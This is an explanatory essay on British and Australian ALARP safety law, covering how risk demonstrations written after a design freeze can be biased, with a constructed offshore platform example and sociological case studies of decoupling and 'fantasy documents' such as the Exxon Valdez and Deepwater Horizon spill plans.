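# ALARP justifications written after the design has been chosen

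## What an ALARP demonstration is and when it should be made

As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) is a standard for controlling risk in British health and safety law. An organization meets it when it has reduced a risk so far that any further measure would cost grossly more than its safety benefit is worth. Australia applies the same standard to offshore oil and gas, and regulators in other countries use versions of it. An ALARP demonstration is an argument, supported by evidence, that no reasonably practicable measure remains to be taken. The duty holder, which is the organization legally responsible for controlling the risk, writes it about its own plant or equipment, usually for a regulator to examine.

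Engineers can use an ALARP demonstration to change what they build if they prepare it while their options are still open, but once they have settled the design they can usually only use it to defend their choice. The case law behind ALARP specifies little about when the demonstration should be made. Most of the pressure to prepare it early comes from regulators and from the way engineering projects run.

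### The duty and the case behind it

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people whom their work puts at risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lawyers shorten this to SFAIRP, while engineers and risk specialists tend to say ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, regards the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal drafting, according to *ALARP "at a glance"*, its primer for new staff. Duties of this kind set a goal and let the duty holder choose how to meet it. The employer therefore has to argue that it has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which it would not have to do under a rule that simply required a guard of a stated height.

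The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when its unsupported side fell and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to secure the roof and sides of every such road. According to CASCAIDr's 2017 summary of the case, the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The Board had never weighed the cost of supporting the road against the danger of leaving it unsupported.

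Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner meets the duty only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". The owner must make this computation "at a point of time anterior to the accident". The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore safety regulator, includes the sentence about timing, but HSE's primer ends its quotation just before it. Old Square Chambers, a set of barristers, gives the source of the passage as page 712 of the 1949 King's Bench reports.

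Asquith's sentence does not require safety analysis to precede design, because the event he named is the accident. The roadway in the case already existed, and an owner who did the weighing ten years after opening it, but a day before the fall, would have done it in time. Asquith did not ask for a document either. The plainest effect of his words is to exclude hindsight by limiting the weighing to the risk and sacrifice that an owner could have estimated before the accident. On a stricter reading, the owner must actually have made the estimate, but even that reading sets no deadline earlier than the accident.

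The UK Supreme Court took a similar view of hindsight in *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a case about factory noise and deafness. It held that whether a workplace is safe depends on the knowledge and standards of the time, not those current when a claim reaches court. The Court was interpreting the word "safe", so the decision supports the reading of Edwards only by analogy.

*Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design* (Stephens and Round, 2017) explains that the prospective operator of a nuclear plant, major chemical site or offshore installation in Britain must show that the design meets the ALARP standard before construction starts. Britain's 2015 construction regulations also apply general principles of prevention to the design phase. The ALARP duty continues for as long as the plant runs, so one demonstration is not enough.

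### The test as a formula

Asquith put no number on "gross". Write C for the cost of a measure, B for its safety benefit in money, and D for the disproportion factor, the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the excess counts as gross. Analysts usually estimate B by multiplying the reduction in an accident's likelihood by a money value for the harm. The duty holder must take the measure unless

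C > D × B.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' association's draft summary of HSE's view, gives the same test as a ratio. The presumption is that the duty holder will adopt a measure unless its cost (C) divided by its benefit (B) exceeds the disproportion factor (D). At D = 1 this would be ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if it pays for itself. Any larger D obliges the duty holder to buy some measures that cost more than their benefits are worth.

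The commonly used values of D come from the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. There, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for high risks to the public. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors took these figures as a starting point, and its inspectors of other hazardous installations used similar rules of thumb. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still repeats the figures in its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, last issued in October 2025.

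None of these figures is law. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, and HSE has never produced an algorithm for it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumed a minimum factor of 1 and mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum, but acknowledged that how the factor should rise with risk was "still unclear". A duty holder who uses "D = 3" in a calculation has therefore made a judgement and needs to defend it.

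ONR allows the cost, C, to include purchase, installation, training and the profit lost while a plant is shut down. If the work extends a shutdown that would have happened anyway, only the extra days count. Whether the duty holder can afford the measure is irrelevant. These rules do not exclude the cost of undoing a finished design, so the result can depend on when the calculation is done.

Most demonstrations are made without calculation. ONR calls the test primarily qualitative, and HSE will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument. For chemical sites, HSE reduced the demonstration to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" ONR's version of the second question, "Why shouldn't this be done?", is better suited to a project that is still being designed.

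### Bands of risk and good practice

Regulators also sort risks into three bands. HSE (1988) introduced the scheme in its guidance on nuclear power stations, which Sir Frank Layfield had recommended in his report on the Sizewell B inquiry, and later expanded it in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). An unacceptable risk is too high even for people in the most dangerous trades, such as offshore fishing or mining, and the duty holder must reduce it almost regardless of cost or stop the activity. A broadly acceptable risk is similar to those people accept when they cross a road or take a routine flight. A tolerable risk falls between these two, and society puts up with it for the sake of some benefit, provided that the duty holder has reduced it to ALARP.

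The legal duty applies to a risk of any size, and ONR rejects the view that ALARP matters only in the tolerable band. A risk can be broadly acceptable even though the duty holder has not yet taken a cheap and useful measure, and it can remain unacceptable after the duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable. In practice, the bands determine how much attention a regulator gives a risk and how deep an argument it expects.

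The mistake also delays work on ALARP. Stephens and Round suspect that company procedures encourage engineers to reserve ALARP for risks in the middle band. Engineers cannot place a risk in a band until they have estimated it, often by quantitative risk analysis (QRA), which calculates accident frequencies and consequences. A company that waits for those estimates will not consider ALARP until near the end of the project.

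For familiar hazards, an ALARP demonstration relies largely on established good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as the standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law in a relevant case. Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status, under which a court will find a defendant at fault for ignoring one unless the defendant complied with the law in some other way. Official guidance, published technical standards and settled industry practice carry less weight. ONR describes the wider concept of good practice as regulatory policy with no legal basis of its own, so a duty holder may depart from it if they achieve at least equal protection.

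Designers of new plant must meet current good practice as a minimum, then ask what else they could reasonably do. They cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than good practice. With new technology there may be little good practice to follow, and the duty holder then has to weigh risk against sacrifice from first principles. The ALARP guidelines that HSE's inspectors use date from 2001 to 2003. HSE (2025) is reviewing them but does not intend to change the principles of the three-band framework.

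### Safety cases

In high-hazard industries, the ALARP demonstration is usually part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The duty holder writes the safety case and the regulator assesses it. A British nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case, and ONR's inspectors examine a sample of it in proportion to the risk. In Australian waters, the operator submits its safety case to NOPSEMA, which accepts or rejects it.

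Under this arrangement, the people who make the argument know the plant best but also have the most invested in its design. NOPSEMA warns operators against "selling" the chosen option and wants them to discuss the merits of the alternatives. Australian regulations do not explicitly require a safety case to list every measure the operator considered, and British law does not explicitly require a separate ALARP document. Regulators in both countries still expect written evidence, and NOPSEMA finds it hard to see how an operator could demonstrate ALARP without mentioning the measures it discarded.

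### Project stages and the design freeze

A large engineering project begins with concept selection, when the team decides what kind of facility to build and roughly how it will work. In oil and gas, the next stage is usually front-end engineering design. Detailed design then turns the concept into layouts, drawings and equipment specifications. Construction follows, and then operation, which may last for decades.

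NOPSEMA describes how the designers of a floating production vessel chose its cargo pumps. They first compared pumps in an enclosed room, where leaking seals could create a fire and gas hazard, with submersible pumps in each oil tank, and chose the submersible type. They then compared hydraulic with electric drive. Electric motors were more likely to ignite gas but exposed fewer people to danger, and the designers judged them safer overall. They finalised the design only after making both comparisons, so they could still have chosen either option each time.

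A design freeze is the point after which changing a design choice means costly rework or delay. A project has many freezes. The concept tends to freeze first, because all later design depends on it. Layout and major equipment freeze during detailed design, as engineers build on one another's drawings and buyers place orders. By the time construction starts, most of the physical design is frozen, and an operator who wants to reduce risk is mostly limited to adding devices, procedures and expensive refits.

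The ALARP demonstration often comes too late, after these freezes, because risk analysis needs information that only the design work can supply, not because anyone is acting in bad faith. Stephens and Round give the example of choosing a fluid to carry waste heat from power generation to an oil and gas process. Steam, pressurised water, mineral oil and glycol differ in pressure, toxicity and flammability, but the usual assessment needs a detailed process design, which engineers can't produce until they have chosen the fluid.

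Inherently safer options, which remove or shrink a hazard instead of adding protection against it, are often the first to be lost because designers have to build them in from the start. On several projects, the two engineers saw safety teams search unrelated documents for past decisions and "back-fit" the ALARP arguments in discussion with the designers. When a decision looked wrong, the schedule no longer left time to seriously consider an alternative. Their account draws on experience across the contracting industry but does not measure how common the practice is.

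### What counts as post hoc justification

A post hoc justification is an argument that someone writes after a decision, to defend it, using reasoning that played no part in making it. A justification written after the decision is therefore not post hoc if it records the reasoning that led to the choice.

Suppose a team compares mineral oil, steam and water as heating fluids for pressure, toxicity and flammability, and chooses oil for those reasons. The engineers write nothing down until the safety case is due a year later. Their document is a delayed record rather than a post hoc justification because it gives their original reasons for choosing oil, though it relies on fallible memory.

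Suppose instead that the team chooses oil because the previous project used it, and a safety engineer later works out why oil is acceptable. The engineer's argument is a post hoc justification even if every sentence in it is true and oil was the best choice.

An analysis that starts early is still a post hoc justification if its answer is already fixed. Suppose a project manager promises the client that the design will use oil, then commissions a comparison of fluids at the start of concept selection. The study comes before the official decision but after the real one, which it cannot change. An inspector who checked only the dates would pass it, so it is better to ask what the team would have done if the comparison had favoured steam.

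## How analysis done after the choice changes the result

After the design freeze, even a team willing to change its mind can do the ALARP calculation without falsifying any figures and still reject a measure it would have had to adopt a year earlier. Changes now cost more, and the company may have already installed something cheaper. The analyst also knows which answer would suit the project and has some freedom in choosing the inputs.

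The example that runs through this section is constructed. Its figures are round numbers and describe no real plant.

### The measure at concept stage

Suppose a company is designing an offshore platform and considers a measure that would prevent 0.02 expected deaths a year, or one death in every fifty years of operation. The platform will run for 25 years. At £2 million per death prevented, and without discounting future years, the benefit is

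B = 0.02 × 25 × £2 million = £1 million.

The company has settled on a disproportion factor, D, of 6, and the measure's benefit, B, is worth £1 million. The company must therefore adopt the measure if it costs no more than D × B, which is £6 million. At concept stage the measure costs £4 million, so the company has to adopt it.

The table shows this result and what happens to it when the company does the sum later or differently.

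| Circumstances | Benefit | Limit at D = 6 | Cost | Cost ÷ benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept stage | £1.0m | £6.0m | £4m | 4 | Required |
| After the design freeze | £1.0m | £6.0m | £22m | 22 | Rejected |
| After a partial measure is in place | £0.4m | £2.4m | £4m | 10 | Rejected |
| With the accident frequency halved | £0.5m | £3.0m | £4m | 8 | Rejected |

The first row depends on D. If D were below 4, as with the 3 that Locke suggested for workers, the company could refuse the measure even at concept stage. British law on this point may change. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, describes a UK nuclear taskforce's November 2025 recommendation to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The taskforce drew on a remark in *Baker v Quantum* that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified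 gloss on statutory wording". Another law firm's summary, Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, reports that the government replied in March 2026 that it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. If D were lower, companies would not have to buy measures like this one at any stage. Delay would still matter for cheaper measures, which would pass the new test early in a project and fail it later.

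### Costs after the freeze

Now suppose the company does the analysis after the freeze. The measure still costs £4 million to buy and install, but engineers must also redraw the pipework around it, fabricators must cut and reweld finished steel, and the platform starts producing late, which brings the total to £22 million. The hazard and the benefit are unchanged, yet the company can now reject the measure even with a D of 10.

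Regulators do not accept every cost a company might count against a safety measure. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* sets out how inspectors of major hazard sites should judge such claims. Under the general principles issued alongside it, a company may count only costs that are "necessary and sufficient" to implement the measure. Under UKOPA's checklist, the company can't use the cost of a deluxe version. If lost production is a major factor in the decision, the company should also show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the balance between cost and risk reduction.

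The checklist also separates lost production from deferred production. Oil that stays in the field while engineers work on the platform can still be sold later, so the company may count only interest on the delayed income and some extra operating costs. Suppose that £12 million of the £22 million is income from oil that the company will produce later, and that the interest and operating costs come to £1 million. The claimed cost then falls to £11 million, which is still well above the £6 million limit.

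### Whether a company can count the cost of its own delay

Much of the remaining cost exists only because the company did its analysis late. Neither HSE's principles nor the checklist settles whether such costs count, and HSE's guidance contains support for both answers.

The argument for counting the extra cost of late changes starts from the meaning of sacrifice, which is what the duty holder would give up by acting now. HSE tells inspectors to measure both risk and sacrifice from "the present situation". It also accepts that an existing plant may carry more risk than a similar new one and still meet the ALARP standard, partly because fitting a measure to a finished plant costs more than designing it in. HSE does not make this depend on why the original designers left the measure out.

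But that allowance is for existing plant. HSE's guidance defines the design stage as everything from concept selection to detailed drawings and specifications, so a design that has been frozen but not built is still in that stage. At concept selection, HSE expects the duty holder to show that the chosen option has the lowest risk, or to justify choosing it if it doesn't. It also expects a new facility to carry no more risk than the best existing facilities that do a comparable job. If a submitted design falls short of ALARP, HSE may reject the safety case, ask the company to consider another option or prevent further work.

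HSE gives some weight to a company's reason for choosing a design. If the business could not exist in any other form, inspectors have to accept the basic design and ask how far the company can reduce its risks. HSE expects such cases to be rare, and a company does not qualify just because it has already ordered the steel.

Counting the costs of delay in full would also reward companies for postponing their analysis. A company that did so would save the £4 million it would otherwise have had to spend, and the more its delay raised the cost of a change, the stronger its case for doing nothing would be. HSE already expects companies to use planned maintenance to keep shutdown costs down. It would be odd to expect this and still let them count the extra cost of missing the cheapest opportunity to make the change, although HSE does not itself draw this conclusion.

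Separating the company's current decision from its earlier one makes the two positions easier to reconcile. The £22 million may well be relevant to whether the company must rebuild the platform today, but it has no bearing on whether the company should have spent £4 million before the freeze. If a demonstration gives only the later figure, the earlier decision goes unexamined, so a reviewer should also ask for the concept-stage price.

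### Installing a cheaper measure first

A company can reach the same result without any rise in cost. Suppose it first installs a partial measure for £0.5 million, which prevents 0.012 deaths a year. Over 25 years the benefit is £0.6 million, which is more than the measure cost, so nobody is likely to object to it.

The full measure would now prevent only the remaining 0.008 deaths a year:

0.008 × 25 × £2 million = £0.4 million.

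The limit falls to £2.4 million, so the company can reject the full measure, which still costs £4 million. The company has spent £3.5 million less than the full measure would have cost and left 0.2 expected deaths unprevented over the life of the platform.

*Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), published by the British offshore industry's trade association, Oil & Gas UK, calls this effect option dependence. A costly measure can be reasonably practicable on its own but not once a simpler one is in place. The guidance does not treat this as an abuse. It suggests also considering factors such as how certain the company is that each measure will work and whether the measure removes the hazard or only limits the harm.

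HSE is stricter, and its inspectors should check that every option for controlling a hazard is compared with the same baseline. If several options pass the test, the company must take the option or combination that leaves the least risk, and HSE will not accept "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". The full measure passes when compared with a platform that has neither measure, since it costs £4 million for a £1 million benefit. The two measures combined also pass, at £4.5 million for the same benefit.

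The order in which the company considers its options also affects the result. For new designs, HSE recommends starting with the safest practicable option and moving to the next safest only if the first fails the ALARP test. Croft (2021), in *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector*, lists a similar principle, "potentially safest first", among ONR's expectations. A company that works in this order considers the full measure first, finds it reasonably practicable and has no need to consider the partial one.

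HSE's rule about baselines works well while both options are still proposals. It helps less once the company has installed the partial measure, because that measure is then part of the present situation and £0.4 million is the correct figure for what the full measure would add. NOPSEMA's *ALARP* (2022) offers a partial safeguard, since Australian operators must show that the measures they adopt for an accident collectively reduce its risk to ALARP. This makes operators consider the whole set of measures instead of only the latest addition, but it does not set the baseline for the calculation.

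A new plant poses a similar difficulty because it has no present situation to compare with. HSE starts instead from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. If the partial measure is good practice, the full one costs an extra £3.5 million for an extra £0.4 million of benefit, a ratio of 8.75, and the company could use HSE's own method to reject the full measure at concept stage. Many economists would defend that result because the extra £3.5 million buys little additional safety. A rejection that starts from a partial measure can therefore be sound, and a reviewer has to find out why the company started there. The starting point is justified if the partial measure is an established industry standard, but not if it is a cheap device that the company installed while a better one was under discussion.

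### Choosing the inputs

In the last row of the table, the analyst halves the assumed frequency of the accident. The benefit falls to £0.5 million and the limit to £3 million, so the £4 million measure fails. A smaller change would also be enough, because £4 million is two-thirds of the original limit and the measure fails if the limit falls by more than a third. Cutting the accident frequency, the number of deaths per accident and the working life of the platform by 15 percent each would bring the limit down to about £3.7 million. An expert could probably defend each of these cuts.

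Real estimates are uncertain enough to leave room for much larger adjustments. HSE acknowledges that an estimate of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. In an example from UKOPA's checklist, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 240, and analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year. The benefit of eliminating it over 25 years comes to £8,200, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the company might reasonably have to spend about £82,000. If the true likelihood were 1 in 10,000 a year, the figure would be £820,000. Whether the company accepted or refused a £300,000 measure could therefore depend on which estimate it used, and the plant would almost certainly close before experience showed which was right.

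Technical conventions such as the discount rate can also decide a close case. Discounting gives less weight to later costs and benefits. HSE recommends an effective rate of 1.5 percent a year for health and safety benefits and 3.5 percent for costs, on the grounds that people value safety more highly as they grow richer. If the company on the platform discounts its benefits at 1.5 percent, counting each year's benefit at the end of that year, the limit is about £4.97 million and it must still buy the measure. If it mistakenly uses 3.5 percent for the benefits too, the limit is about £3.96 million and the measure fails by less than £50,000.

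The treatment of savings can have the same effect. Suppose that, with the accident frequency halved, the measure would also avoid £0.2 million of damage to the platform. Under the checklist, the company subtracts this from the cost, and the measure fails because the remaining £3.8 million exceeds the £3 million limit. Some companies instead add avoided damage to the benefit, which raises the benefit to £0.7 million and the limit to £4.2 million, so the measure passes. According to the checklist, the second practice favours safety because the company multiplies the savings by D along with the other benefits.

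Regulators and industry bodies respond to this freedom by asking for caution. HSE wants "cautious best estimates" of risk and realistic costs. Where an accident could be severe, Oil & Gas UK advises companies to make their assessments conservative enough that errors in the inputs are unlikely to lead them to a less safe option. HSE also expects companies to check whether varying their assumptions changes the answer, particularly when they use the analysis to argue against a measure.

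UKOPA's checklist has the most specific rule. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, and unless the analyst has already used the extreme value, a rejection is not compelling if the ratio of cost to benefit exceeds D by less than that factor. The ratio is 8 with the accident frequency halved, or 1.3 times D, and 10 after the partial measure, or 1.7 times D. Neither rejection is compelling by this rule.

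The late analysis passes because its ratio of 22 is 3.7 times D. Sensitivity checks on the inputs are therefore a weak protection against delay, since the extra costs are real and can outweigh any doubt about the risk. The rules on costs help, because once the company counts its deferred oil properly, the £11 million bill is only 1.8 times the limit and no longer a compelling reason to refuse. This does not oblige the company to rebuild the platform, but the company needs a better argument than its original one.

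### HSE's research on pitfalls

HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*, published in 2003 as research report RR151, presents the second stage of a project by the Health and Safety Laboratory. The researchers searched the literature for critiques of risk assessment methods and summarised how HSE's divisions evaluate the assessments they receive. They then used 26 case studies, including some from the railways and one involving a tanker at a dock, to illustrate good practice and the pitfalls HSE had encountered.

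One of the pitfalls is carrying out a risk assessment to "justify a decision that has already been made". The researchers listed it alongside errors of method, such as misusing cost-benefit analysis or using a generic assessment where a site needs its own. Another pitfall is "salami slicing", in which a company divides a dangerous job among several workers so that the risk to each looks small. The list also includes failing to consider what more the company could do, and doing nothing with the assessment's results.

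The cases came from problems HSE had already met, so they show that companies do write assessments to defend settled decisions, but not how often. The technical errors on the list are also poor evidence of motive on their own, because an analyst with no stake in the answer can misuse a generic assessment, and one defending a fixed decision can avoid every error.

### Reverse ALARP

The research report also lists reverse ALARP, which means using cost-benefit analysis to argue for removing a safety measure that already exists, or for not restoring one that has failed. Suppose that the company did install the £4 million measure on its platform. After 20 years it breaks down, and the repair would cost £1.5 million. The platform has five years left, so the benefit of the repair is

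0.02 × 5 × £2 million = £0.2 million,

and the limit is £1.2 million. By this sum the company can leave the measure broken, even though its workers face 0.02 more expected deaths a year than they did before the breakdown.

Oil & Gas UK rejects the argument. It reasons that because the company once installed the measure, repairing or reinstalling it must be good practice, so HSE's rule against using cost-benefit analysis to undercut good practice applies.

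The association's inference goes a little too far, because a company may have installed more protection than good practice ever required. Applied strictly, the rule would discourage companies from adding anything they might later have to maintain. It is still a sensible default. A plant's remaining life shrinks every year, so without the rule an operator could abandon one measure after another as closure approached, while the annual risk to workers grew.

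Companies may still withdraw a measure when the hazard has changed. Oil & Gas UK gives the example of a hazard that no longer exists. HSE's general principles permit companies to relax controls when circumstances change if risks remain ALARP, but its instructions for major hazard sites describe such relaxation as exceptional. Their examples are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

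Reverse ALARP resembles the late justification of a new design, because in both cases the company uses the cost of changing the plant to defend leaving it as it is. However, an operator might calculate the value of a repair before deciding whether to make it, and be ready to act on the result. That would be a reverse ALARP argument but not a post hoc justification, and HSE would still object to it.

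A regulator finds it harder to challenge a late justification for a new design than one for abandoning an existing measure. With an existing measure, the inspector can point to equipment that the company once thought worth buying. If the designers never adopted the measure, the inspector has to know that it was possible, either from good practice elsewhere or from a record of the options the designers considered.

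## Why organizations produce safety documents that do not guide decisions

A company that writes its ALARP demonstration after the design freeze may spend months on a document that cannot change what it builds. Sociologists have studied such documents since the 1970s. Their usual explanation is that the document helps the company persuade regulators, investors, courts and its own staff that managers are acting responsibly. Most of this research concerns emergency plans, audits and general safety paperwork, so it applies to ALARP only by analogy. Much of it is also theory illustrated with cases.

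### Decoupling

Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s kept finding that daily work in organizations did not follow the official rules and charts. To explain why organizations still produced so many of them, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that formal structure spreads because outsiders expect it, and not only because it coordinates work efficiently, which was the accepted explanation. Once the law, the professions and public opinion treat a safety department as the mark of a responsible company, a company without one looks negligent, whether or not the department prevents accidents. They called these shared expectations myths because people take them for granted without checking their effects.

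A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. A close parallel to the ALARP calculation is an econometric analysis, which can reassure investors and customers even if nobody reads, understands or believes it. If a plan fails, managers can point to the analysis as proof that they decided prudently.

Following every outside expectation would disrupt an organization's work, because general rules often conflict and fit particular cases badly. Organizations cope by decoupling, which means letting the formal structure and the daily work run separately. They comply ceremonially, observing the form of a rule for appearances. They also avoid collecting data that would show whether the structure works. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore their cure rates. Outside bodies often cooperate, because accepting a credential at face value is easier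 than inspecting what lies behind it. Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan considered the resulting confidence and good faith "in no way fraudulent" and thought it might even bring out people's best efforts.

Decoupling, the separation of an organization's documents from its decisions, should be strongest where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Protection against major accidents is an extreme case. In the platform example, the missing measure would have prevented 0.02 expected deaths a year. If each accident kills one worker, about 60 percent of such platforms would get through 25 years without that accident even if no company fitted the measure. A regulator therefore learns little from a clean record about whether the ALARP argument was sound, and has to rely mainly on the paperwork.

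*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two types of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out, as when a company promises to compare design options and never does. In means-ends decoupling, the organization carries out the policy, but the policy does little for the goal, as when a company holds every workshop and fills in every worksheet six months after choosing the concept. An auditor who looks for missing records can catch the first problem but not the second, because the late workshops still produce a complete file.

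Ceremonial rules can also become real practice. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) reports his observations of an American elementary school where a new principal enforced accountability rules that teachers had treated as a formality. Their classroom work changed, and many of them found the change distressing. If a company hires engineers to write ceremonial safety cases, some of those engineers may likewise start asking for design changes.

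*Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, the body that investigates safety failures in English health care, says that aviation, nuclear power and rail achieved "transformative reductions in harm" by making safety management a regulatory requirement. Technology in those industries also improved over the same decades, so the rules cannot account for all of the reduction. The claim is still a fair warning against assuming that all safety paperwork is for show.

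### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, applied similar ideas to plans for disasters. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Clarke spent ten days in Alaska that July researching *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*. He conducted about twenty interviews and studied the contingency plans, mainly the one by Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, which was mainly responsible for the immediate response.

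Alyeska's plan was 248 pages long, perhaps two-thirds of them maps and lists of equipment. State regulators had insisted, over the company's objections, that the plan include a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels. Alyeska gave this scenario two pages of detail and called such a spill "highly unlikely". The table compares the scenario's assumptions with what happened.

| | Alyeska's large-spill scenario | The 1989 spill |
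|---|---|---|
| Weather | 5-knot winds and seas under 5 feet | Calm at first, then 70 mph winds by the third day |
| Floating barriers (booms) | At the ship within 5 hours | Around the ship after about 35 hours |
| Chemical dispersant | No estimate of the time needed | 4,000 gallons on hand, with nearly 500,000 needed |
| Coordination | Flawless communication between agencies | Officials reluctant to make decisions on their own |

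Alyeska also predicted that crews would recover 65 percent of the oil from the sea and shore. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, a 2010 essay for the University of Chicago Press, Clarke wrote that recovering even 20 percent would count as success and that no response on open water had ever done so. The planners had assumed that methods that could work for a small spill in sheltered water would, with little change, work for a huge one.

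In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise more than anyone can deliver and rest on wishful thinking instead of experience. Such plans cannot guide people in an emergency, but he argued that they serve organizations and the public as symbols of control and order.

The book covers about a dozen cases, and Guillén (2001) describes several of them in a review for *Administrative Science Quarterly*. The US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that set out lines of command and named replacements for officials who died. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Electricity companies based their planning for nuclear accidents on their experience of storms and other natural disasters, which they handled often and well. But evacuating a place as crowded as Long Island during a reactor accident would take a long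 time even if nobody panicked, and emergency workers might go home to look after their families.

The companies could present an open uncertainty as an acceptable risk by treating an accident they knew little about as a larger version of one they understood. An ALARP analyst can do the same by applying failure rates from familiar equipment to a new design. The arithmetic may be correct, but it relies on the analyst's judgement that the equipment and the design are similar enough, and a reader may never notice that judgement.

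Clarke thought more than greed led companies to write fantasy documents. Alaska's environmental regulator approved Alyeska's plan, and the Coast Guard had reduced its own ability to track ships near Valdez. According to Guillén, Clarke's book presents such plans as the outcome of conflict among companies, regulators, courts, protest groups and others. A regulator that demands proof of control where nobody has control is therefore partly responsible for the fantasy document it receives.

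Guillén mainly criticized Clarke for vacillating over whether fantasy documents do nothing or make matters worse. Late in the book, Clarke argued that they reduce vigilance and discourage learning. Guillén suspected that this was right but wanted better evidence. The Alaskan case is consistent with Clarke's argument but does not prove it. Alyeska weakened its specialist spill team in the early 1980s, but years without a large spill might have led it to do so whatever the plan contained.

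A plan can help coordinate people even if its forecasts are hopeless. Clarke acknowledged that parts of the Alaskan plans were very good and that one of their main functions was to divide work between agencies. Coordination still failed in the 1989 spill. When neither Exxon nor the state protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, local fishers pooled their money and bought booms from as far away as Japan. A late ALARP demonstration can likewise be useful even if it did not influence the design, because operators may consult it for years to find out which valves and alarms they have to maintain.

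### BP's plan for the Gulf of Mexico

The blowout on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig in April 2010 later tested Clarke's idea. According to *Deepwater Horizon/BP Oil Spill*, BP claimed in its spill-response plan for the whole Gulf of Mexico that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day with standard technology. It expected even a worst-case spill to do minimal harm to wildlife, including walruses, sea otters and sea lions, none of which live in the Gulf. Among the experts BP planned to call on after a spill was a marine biologist who had died years earlier. For one source of equipment, BP gave the web address of a Japanese entertainment site.

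The well flowed for 87 days, and the claimed recovery rate was about nine times the rate at which oil escaped. But the US government's *Oil Budget Calculator* (2010) estimated that skimming, the main standard method for lifting oil off the water, collected about 3 percent of the oil.

BP had calculated a worst-case flow of 162,000 barrels a day from the well, nearly three times the real figure, although Clarke guessed while the oil was still flowing that it had never modelled anything close to a worst case. The fantasy was in the planned response, as it had been in Alaska, where Alyeska's large scenario was close to the size of the real spill. A reviewer who checks only whether a company has considered a severe enough accident would have passed both plans.

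Clarke's critics can object that any plan looks foolish after it fails. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggest that investigators balance hindsight bias against possible optimism in the original assessment, whose writers may have assumed that all the safety equipment and emergency procedures would work. A fair test considers only what the writers could have checked at the time, and Asquith limited the weighing of risk in *Edwards* in the same way. BP's plan does badly on that test. Anyone could have looked up where walruses live or telephoned the biologist, and evidence about recovery on open water was available from a 1979 blowout in the Gulf that had released oil for nearly ten months.

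Hindsight makes it especially hard to estimate how common fantasy documents are, because few people read the spill plans of companies that never have a spill. Clarke's nuclear war cases show that a critic can identify an implausible plan before a disaster, but he chose cases that illustrated his argument, so they do not show what share of all plans are implausible.

### Reviews that cannot find bad news

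Regulators and companies rely on audits to catch such documents. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) that auditors often cannot do this. They can rarely examine the work itself, so they examine the organization's system for controlling it, mostly through records. Organizations respond by producing records that suit auditors. The audit becomes a ritual whose completion comforts everyone, although it may reveal little about the work. Power also described an opposite outcome, colonization, in which auditors' demands take over the work and change how people do it.

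Risk&Regulation's *Artefacts of risk management* raises a related question about risk registers, the lists in which organizations record their risks and who is dealing with them. Staff may later need the register to show that they acted properly. If they write it mainly for that purpose, accountability could displace managing the risks.

*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) notes how little research there is on how well safety audits perform, and examines what investigators mean when they blame poor auditing for an accident. Peter Bateman of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard* summarises Hutchinson's research as finding that audits missed the weak signals of disaster and served more as a source of comfort. Accident reports are a biased sample for judging audits, because they leave out cases where an audit prevented an accident.

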